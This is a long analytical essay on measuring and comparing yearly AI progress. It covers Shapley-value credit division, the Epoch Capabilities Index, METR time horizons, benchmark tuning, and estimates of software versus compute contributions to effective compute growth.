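Hindsight has the same weakness as capability counts, because it gave every event the same weight. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected that one of the few basic-science events was the invention of the transistor, which transformed electronics but counted no more than a modest improvement to a component. The Hindsight report warned against drawing conclusions about the value of science as a whole, and said that nobody would likely have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids.

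Tracing backward from a success also leaves out the failures. Kostoff notes that research sponsors prefer this method partly because they have little interest in work that may have led to nothing. The history of diffusion models shows that one paper from 2015 became important, but not how many other papers from that year led to nothing. Comparing the research of 2015 with that of 2017 would require sampling from everything published in each year and tracking what came of it.

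### Dividing the credit

Even a complete history may not allow us to add up the contributions. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had hoped to calculate the return on research spending but did not manage to. Over 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon, so the Office would have had to divide the cost of each event among its uses. The advances in a weapon also reinforced one another, so together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

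Suppose a new idea and more compute together raise capability by 10 units. More compute with the old method would add 2. The idea alone would add nothing, because it works only at large scale.

| Inputs available | Gain in capability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Idea only | 0 |
| More compute only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

One way to credit an input is to measure how much of the gain would be lost without it. Removing the idea lowers the gain from 10 to 2, a loss of 8, and removing the extra compute lowers it from 10 to 0, a loss of 10. These losses sum to 18, which is more than the whole gain. Another way is to credit each input with what it achieves alone, but the idea alone achieves 0 and the extra compute alone achieves 2, which leaves 8 of the 10 units uncredited.

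The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. The Shapley value of an input is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For n inputs, with v as the gain from any set of them, it is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

where the sum covers every possible order. With two inputs there are only two orders:

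| Order of arrival | Added by the idea | Added by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, then compute | 0 | 10 |
| Compute, then idea | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 6 |

The shares now sum to 10. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares sum to the total gain, inputs that play identical roles get equal shares, an input that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two separate gains are combined, each input's shares are added together.

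These conditions are reasonable, but the result depends on how we list the inputs. Suppose two papers contributed the idea, and it works only if researchers have both. Each paper then gets 8/3 units, or about 2.7, and compute gets the remaining 4.7. Research's total rises from 4 units to 5.3 only because we counted one idea as two inputs. A historian who divides the research behind ChatGPT into many contributions will therefore tend to give research more credit than one who mentions only the transformer.

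Applying the rule also requires knowing what would have happened in cases that never occurred. The seven steps behind ChatGPT have 128 possible combinations, including GPT-3's computing budget without the transformer, or human rankings without a large language model. Nobody has measured most of these. Kostoff calls the division of costs and benefits among researchers and funders highly arbitrary, though somewhat less so for broad groups than for individuals. The problem remains open, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists measuring and attributing the returns to research as the first question to study, followed by what would have happened without a given investment.

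An idea may also deserve less credit if someone else would soon have found it. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published a closely related way of generating pictures from noise, starting from different mathematics. If they or others would have reached practical diffusion a year after Ho's team, then Ho's team deserves credit for bringing it forward by roughly a year, but not for all the pictures that people have since made with the method. The Shapley calculation above leaves this out because it treats the idea as either present or absent.

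### Three rules for dating progress

Anyone ranking years must assign each gain to a date. Suppose researchers published the example's idea in 2017, and a laboratory bought the extra compute and released a product in 2022. Three rules for dating the gain give different results.

| Rule | Credit to 2017 | Credit to 2022 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the idea | 10 | 0 | When did researchers make the discoveries that later mattered? |
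| Year of use | 0 | 10 | When did people gain the ability? |
| Divided credit (Shapley) | 4 | 6 | How much did each year's work contribute to the gain? |

Crediting a capability to the year of the idea behind it suits someone who wants to know when research was most productive, for instance to learn which conditions helped. It gives no credit to the people who built the chips, paid for the training or made the method reliable. It also requires choosing among several ideas, so ChatGPT could be credited to 1986, 2014 or 2017.

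The year of use is the right date for studying effects on jobs, schools or elections, since a method has no such effects until people can use it. It is also the easiest date to find, if everyone agrees on what counts as use. But in the example, using it assigns the whole gain to 2022, including the 8 units that would have been impossible without work done five years earlier.

Dividing the credit is the fairest of the three when work from several years was necessary, but it needs the most information. The split in the example depends on knowing that compute alone would have added 2 units. If it would have added 6, the idea's share would fall from 4 to 2. For a real product, a range of shares under different assumptions would reflect this uncertainty better than a single number.

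Two of the rules, the year-of-idea rule and divided credit, also require revising the credit given to past years. In 2018 almost nobody would have called 2015 an important year for generating images from text, because diffusion models, which date from that year, did not yet work well. Both rules now give 2015 more credit. Recent years still lack credit for any discoveries that have yet to prove useful, so a table of the best research years made today is biased against them.

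## Can a single scale of capability compare different years?

Dividing the credit for a gain assumes that capability can be measured in units, so that one year's work can add 4 units and another's 6. Researchers have built two scales that might supply such units. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models tested on different ones. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Both scales rank models believably and show progress speeding up in 2024. But the choice of units affects how much more progress one year had than another, and sometimes changes which year had more.

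### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of its tasks right and others wrong. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. No single test can therefore measure both the step from GPT to GPT-2 and the step from o1 to o3. Ho, Denain and colleagues give both examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and note that models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years of the benchmark's introduction, and sometimes within months.

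Even in the useful range, a percentage is a poor unit of progress, because scores rise from low to high much faster on some benchmarks than on others.

### How the index connects different tests

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that each model has one number for its capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The three numbers predict the model's score:

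score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level score close to 0%, and models far above it score close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model tested on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. For the same reason, researchers can compare the results with training compute, to estimate software progress, or with pretraining loss.

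Models that took more than one test connect those that never took the same one. Suppose test A has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, and that four models have these scores:

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 120 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 150 |
| S | not taken | 73% | 160 |

We can turn the formula around to get capability from a score:

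C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Test A then gives P a capability of 120, Q about 140 and R about 150. R scored 50% on test B, so B's difficulty must be 150. Q is 10 points below that and scored 27%, which implies a slope of 0.1. We can now use B's difficulty and slope to place S at 160. S is 40 points above P, although no test compared them directly.

The example also shows that a small change in one score can shift the distances between models. If R had scored 97% on test A, its capability would be about 155. Test B would then have a difficulty of 155 and a gentler slope, and S would move up to about 170. Those two extra percentage points for R would widen the gap between P and S from 40 points to 50, without changing the order of the four models. The real calculation uses many more connections, so one score matters less, but scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark still carry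 little information.

The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

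The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a 2026 revision that made the calculation Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best estimate. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because the uncertainty in every other model's score is measured relative to them.

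The same source gives a real example of two benchmarks with equal difficulty but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The same improvement would therefore look more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

### Yearly gains on the index

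Epoch AI's published table of scores from before the revision covers models up to December 2025. The gain for each year is the best score at the end of that year minus the best score at the end of the year before.

| Year | Best model so far at year's end | Score | Uncertainty range | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | 9.6 |
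| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 11.7 |

The largest gain came in 2024, which many users experienced as a slowdown. The gain for 2022 is modest, and ChatGPT adds nothing to it because the table dates GPT-3.5 to March of that year. Counting new capabilities would rank these years very differently.

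The figures for 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence because the ranges for GLaM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap heavily. The order of 2024 and 2025 depends on a single release date. OpenAI released o1 on December 17, 2024, and the next best model of that year, o1-mini, scored 136.4. If OpenAI had waited fifteen more days, the gain for 2024 would be 10.6 and the gain for 2025 would be 17.6. Exact release dates matter less when the periods compared are two years or longer.

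### How METR estimates a time horizon

Points on the index have no meaning outside it, so it is hard to know how much progress 10 points represent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

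METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, H is the 50% horizon and s sets how sharply success falls. If H is 8 hours and s is 1, the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then only a quarter of the 50% horizon. The eight hours describe how long the task would take a person. The model itself may finish in minutes.

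The curve is a convenient choice, and other shapes are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with one in which the chance of success halves each time human working time increases by a fixed amount, as it would if a fatal mistake were equally likely in each minute of work. On a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, the two curves ranked models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. The curves can differ more at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the second curve gives an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours, while the first gives 2 hours.

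METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

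| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (March 2025) | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update | current rate | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

METR changed the tasks between the last two rows, so they do not show that progress slowed in 2026. Even over the same period, since 2023, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones gave 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which made progress between them look faster. METR believes the new set is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

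### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

The main difficulty is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks is expensive because a skilled person needs more than three working days for a 27-hour task, and one person's time is a poor guide to how long others would take.

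The shortage was already severe when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is over 12 times the bottom. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would take about 13 months to grow that much, so the measurement could hardly distinguish one year's best model from the next year's. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

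Errors in the human times distort comparisons between years less than they distort the horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to see how much such errors matter. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, and counting the failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

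The time people take on a task is not a steady measure of how hard it is for AI, which is a larger problem for comparing years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

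Version 1.1 gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. About three of the roughly four doublings between them were in the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so counting doublings probably exaggerates progress in 2023 and 2024 compared with later years.

### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

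A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so in its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI tested eight curves by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, through others that bent upward by various amounts, to a hyperbola, which reached infinity at a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve using only the AI models released up to some cutoff, predicted the following months and measured the error. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test, judging the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

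The study used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a WeirdML index. On the first three, a single straight line from 2023 onward predicted badly. The best predictor across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study gives strong evidence of a speed-up but does not establish its exact size or shape.

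The distinction between a jump and a faster trend matters for comparing years. A jump happens once, so the year it occurs in will look unusually good even if the pace afterward is no faster. A faster trend increases the gain in every later year. The study found both. The researchers already knew that reasoning models had appeared, so a good result for the two-line model does not mean that someone in 2023 could have predicted the change.

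WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not specially trained their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, or at all.

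A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best index score rose by 90% in April 2024, and the growth rate of METR's horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. Both increases came in the same year, though they differed considerably in size. The index doesn't use human working time, so the problem that Fithian found, easy doublings on METR's scale, cannot explain the whole speed-up.

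There is some evidence of another speed-up since then. METR examined Anthropic's research in the fall of 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

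### What "twice as much progress" means

Suppose the best time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2 in one year and from 8 hours to 16 in another. Each year saw one doubling, so the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. In working time, the second year added eight times as much. A third year, in which the horizon goes from 1 hour to 4, makes things worse:

| Change in the horizon | Doublings | Hours added |
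|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 | 3 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 1 | 8 |

The year when the figure rose from 1 hour to 4 saw the most progress if we count doublings, but the year when it rose from 8 hours to 16 saw the most by a wide margin if we count hours. Both rankings use the same measurements, so a better test would not settle the disagreement.

Counting doublings and counting hours give equally different results with real estimates. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the 2025 rate had continued until December, the horizon would have doubled about 2.0 times in 2024 and 2.7 times in 2025. It would then be accurate to say that 2025 had about 1.4 times as much progress as 2024, measured in doublings, or over seven times as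 much, measured in hours added to the horizon.

The choice of scale also decides whether there was a speed-up to explain. A horizon that doubles every seven months adds more hours each year than the year before, so in hours AI was already accelerating before 2024. Epoch AI's finding is about the logarithm of the horizon, on which steady doubling is a straight line. The index behaves similarly. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relates a model's capability score to the logarithm of its time horizon:

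horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On this estimate, the yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. Equal steps on the index correspond to equal numbers of doublings because its designers chose an S-shaped curve, so the index is not independent evidence for counting in doublings rather than hours.

Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Hours suit someone who values AI by the working time it could save on a single task. Doublings suit someone who wants to extend a trend, because the trend has been steadier in doublings. Without choosing a unit, we can say that the best models at the end of 2024 were better than the best of 2023, and that those at the end of 2025 were better still, but we can't say which improvement was larger.

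### When rankings agree but distances do not

A study of AI prices shows how much can depend on the distances between models even when nobody disputes their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked how fast AI became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026 after allowing for improvements in quality. Posted prices rose slightly, but the models on sale got much better. To work out the price at constant quality, Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a formula much like Epoch AI's, and estimated how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of capability. In logarithms,

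change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − β × change in average capability

where β is the extra price per unit. All of the estimated fall comes from the last term, so it depends on the capability scale.

Ten benchmarks connect the older models on this scale to the newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they were harder for models from some years than for equally capable models from other years, and six showed such signs. This would happen if newer models had seen the questions during training, but it could have other causes. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six, the two versions ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in price changed a great deal. Zhu repeated the comparison with three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability scores.

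| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall with all ten | Yearly fall without the six | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |
| Pull uncertain scores toward the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Average over random draws of each score | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |

Zhu chose the last method before seeing the results. It gives a difference of 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The method is also known to understate how strongly price depends on capability, which would hide part of any real difference. Zhu does not know which method is right, and concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels or increments.

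The result is more a warning about comparing years than a direct measurement of error. Dropping the six benchmarks hardly changed the total improvement in capability over the period, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations when uncertainty was ignored. But the price attached to each unit fell by about half. The pace of progress on a capability scale may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than the price index is. Other figures calculated from the scale, such as the value of a year's progress, could have the same problem as the price index.

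### Are models tuned to the tests?

An obvious objection to both scales is that laboratories can train for the benchmarks they know people watch. Epoch AI concedes that a model can be optimized for particular benchmarks without improving generally. Ho and colleagues found signs of specialization in their own data. Claude models scored above what their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, and below it on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If every laboratory trained harder for benchmarks after 2023, the scales would show faster progress than users experienced.

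The usual reply is that an index of dozens of benchmarks is much harder to inflate than a single benchmark, and there is good evidence for this. Ho and colleagues estimated the link between capability scores and time horizons from about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same exercise. A score that only reflected preparation for particular tests would be unlikely to predict results on METR's tasks so well. Zhu's correlation of 0.998 is also reassuring, since it means that the six most suspicious benchmarks did not determine which models ranked highest.

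The reply is weaker against the broader objection that laboratories have improved models at all the tasks a computer can check, and much less at other tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so good predictions of time horizons cannot rule this out. The November 2026 update therefore included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one date, so METR will have to repeat the tasks with later models to know whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming.

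Figures from inside the companies suggest that benchmark progress may overstate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research tasks with the horizons the index predicts. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect comparisons between years, for the same reason that a constant error in human times does not. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a different rate, but more data of this kind could.

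## How much of a gain comes from research rather than from more computing power?

Better algorithms and data have probably accounted for between a third and three-quarters of recent growth in effective compute, and greater computing power for the rest. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how fast software improves, with error bars running from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. The estimates are also averages over several years, so they are better suited to splitting a decade's growth between the two sources than to ranking individual years.

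### Expressing a better method as extra compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new method's line on the earlier graph of capability against training compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so a given distance always represents the same ratio of compute.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows:

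1. Train a model with compute C using the old method, and measure its performance.
2. Add the new method, keep C the same, and measure the higher performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 120, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new method raises the score to 127 with the same compute. The old method would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 127, so the gain is 5. In general, if

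capability = k × ln(compute) + b

then a method that raises b by Δb has a compute-equivalent gain of e^(Δb/k). The slope k matters as much as the improvement itself. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same 7-point improvement would be worth 25 times the compute.

The third step is usually the hardest, because nobody has trained the larger model needed for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and could often give only a lower bound. For example, a small model called Toolformer, which can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and math. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

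The gain can also vary enormously from task to task. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT used about 0.3% of the original training compute. It produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold in following instructions and more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, but no gain on many others. A single figure for InstructGPT's contribution to the research stock would therefore depend almost entirely on which tasks the average included.

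### Two ways to estimate the yearly rate

To measure a year's software progress, researchers need the combined gain from everything that changed. They usually work from existing models and need each one's training compute, capability and release date.

The simpler approach is to choose an old score and look for later models that match it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 15 months.

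The compute needed to reach a given score may fall faster for some scores than for others, so the measured gain from research depends on the score chosen. The alternative is to fit a statistical model of capability, compute and time to all the data, which in effect averages over the scores. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did this for about a hundred computer-vision models and estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, this approach needs a lot of data and assumes a particular relationship between size and performance, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

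For language models, the relationship can be written as

L = L₀ + p / (N × e^(ut))^α + q / (D × e^(vt))^β

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. L₀ is error that no model could avoid, and p, q, α and β are constants. Software makes each parameter more effective at rate u and each piece of text more effective at rate v. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so software efficiency grows by a factor of e^(u+v) a year.

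### The main estimates

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted about 90 versions of this equation to data on how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank collection. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, compute efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year.

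The best-known number from the paper is a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, although Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) quote it for 2012 to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho's team started in 2014, the year of their earliest model with known training compute. They call the figure a naive extrapolation, and no gain in their data reached 10,000 times. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, the gain over ten years is about 20,000 times. The two ends of the interval for that halving time give gains of about 340 and 107 million times.

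The same data are of little use for judging individual years. Ho's team compared the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, with faster progress afterward. They do not regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up, because the test could easily miss one or measure it wrongly. They also estimated that the transformer, introduced in 2017, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of software progress at the average rate, which supports the view that 2017 was a big year for research.

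In December 2025, Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks and estimated faster progress. They measured the slope k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in a family differ in size but share a training method, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

That sixfold rate could be far off, because it depends on a slope estimated from only 12 models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Estimating the slope from every model with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7 times a year, but this probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. Matching models directly within ten narrow ranges of capability gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year,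 with a median of about 10.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by METR's time horizon. Within two families of models, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a laboratory relying only on compute would have to multiply its compute by about 14 each year to double its horizon every seven months. If its compute grows fourfold a year, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 3.4. Using compute estimates for the models METR had tested, the researchers put this factor at 3.5, with an interval from 1.9 to 37.

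The best guess of tenfold a year mentioned earlier comes from a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, in which Anson Ho, the lead author on both Ho papers, examined these and other estimates. One of his examples compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model scores much higher on the exam benchmark MMLU. Ho used other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score. He arrived at software progress of 2 to 5 times a year, or 32 to 3,125 times over five years.

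| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, statistical model | Combined benchmarks, three model families for the slope | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct matching | Ten ranges of capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, two model families for the slope | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
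| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | One benchmark | 2–5 | |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Review of the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

### Dividing the credit in logarithms

If software efficiency grows by a factor of s in a year and training compute by a factor of c, software's share of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, is

log s / (log s + log c)

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. With c rounded to 4, the shares are:

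| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Software's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 33% | 67% |
| 6 times | 24 times | 56% | 44% |
| 10 times | 40 times | 62% | 38% |
| 50 times | 200 times | 74% | 26% |

If computing power grows fourfold a year, software contributes more than compute only if it improves more than fourfold a year. The estimates fall on both sides of that rate, so they do not settle which mattered more. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, which would put the rate above fourfold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. Small differences in that share can imply very large differences in the rate. With compute growing fourfold, a 60% share implies that software improves 8 times a year,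 which is close to Ho's best guess, but an 80% share implies 256 times.

Using logarithms to divide credit avoids a problem in the earlier example of an idea that worked only at large scale, where the amount each input added depended on which came first. A tenfold gain from research adds the same amount to log effective compute whether it comes before or after the extra compute, so each input's Shapley value is its share of the total increase in log effective compute.

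But this is a share of effective compute, and other scales give different answers. According to the 2024 paper, physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, and software contributed a further factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the combined growth is 42%. The researchers also used Shapley values to divide up the fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. According to Epoch AI's summary, algorithms produced only 5% to 40% of those gains.

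The average split can also be misleading for a particular year or company. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 is also more capable, so the formula attributes more than 100% of the improvement to software. Much of the improvement came from post-training, which OpenAI scaled up on a smaller model.

Research and computing power aren't fully separate, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of computing power for experiments drives software progress. If they are right, some of the progress attributed to software is due to computing power.

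### Objections to the estimates

With so little data, a single unusual model can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency really improved fivefold every month, it would grow about 240 million times (5^12) in a year. More likely, the two companies differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute.

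Anson Ho replies that several approaches all point to gains of several times a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical of such agreement, and compares three sources with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it appears. The first is the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates efficiency gains of about three times a year in running models, and these need not match the gains in training them.

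Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so many of the figures are outsiders' estimates. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the estimated yearly rate of software progress. But if outsiders overestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones, software has improved faster than they think.

Some training compute also goes uncounted. DistilBERT, which learned from the larger language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the final training run shows a more than 30-fold gain, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. The 2025 study therefore left out models known to have learned this way. Including them changed the central estimate only from 6 to 5, but companies often do not disclose how they trained a model, so some of these models may have remained in the data.

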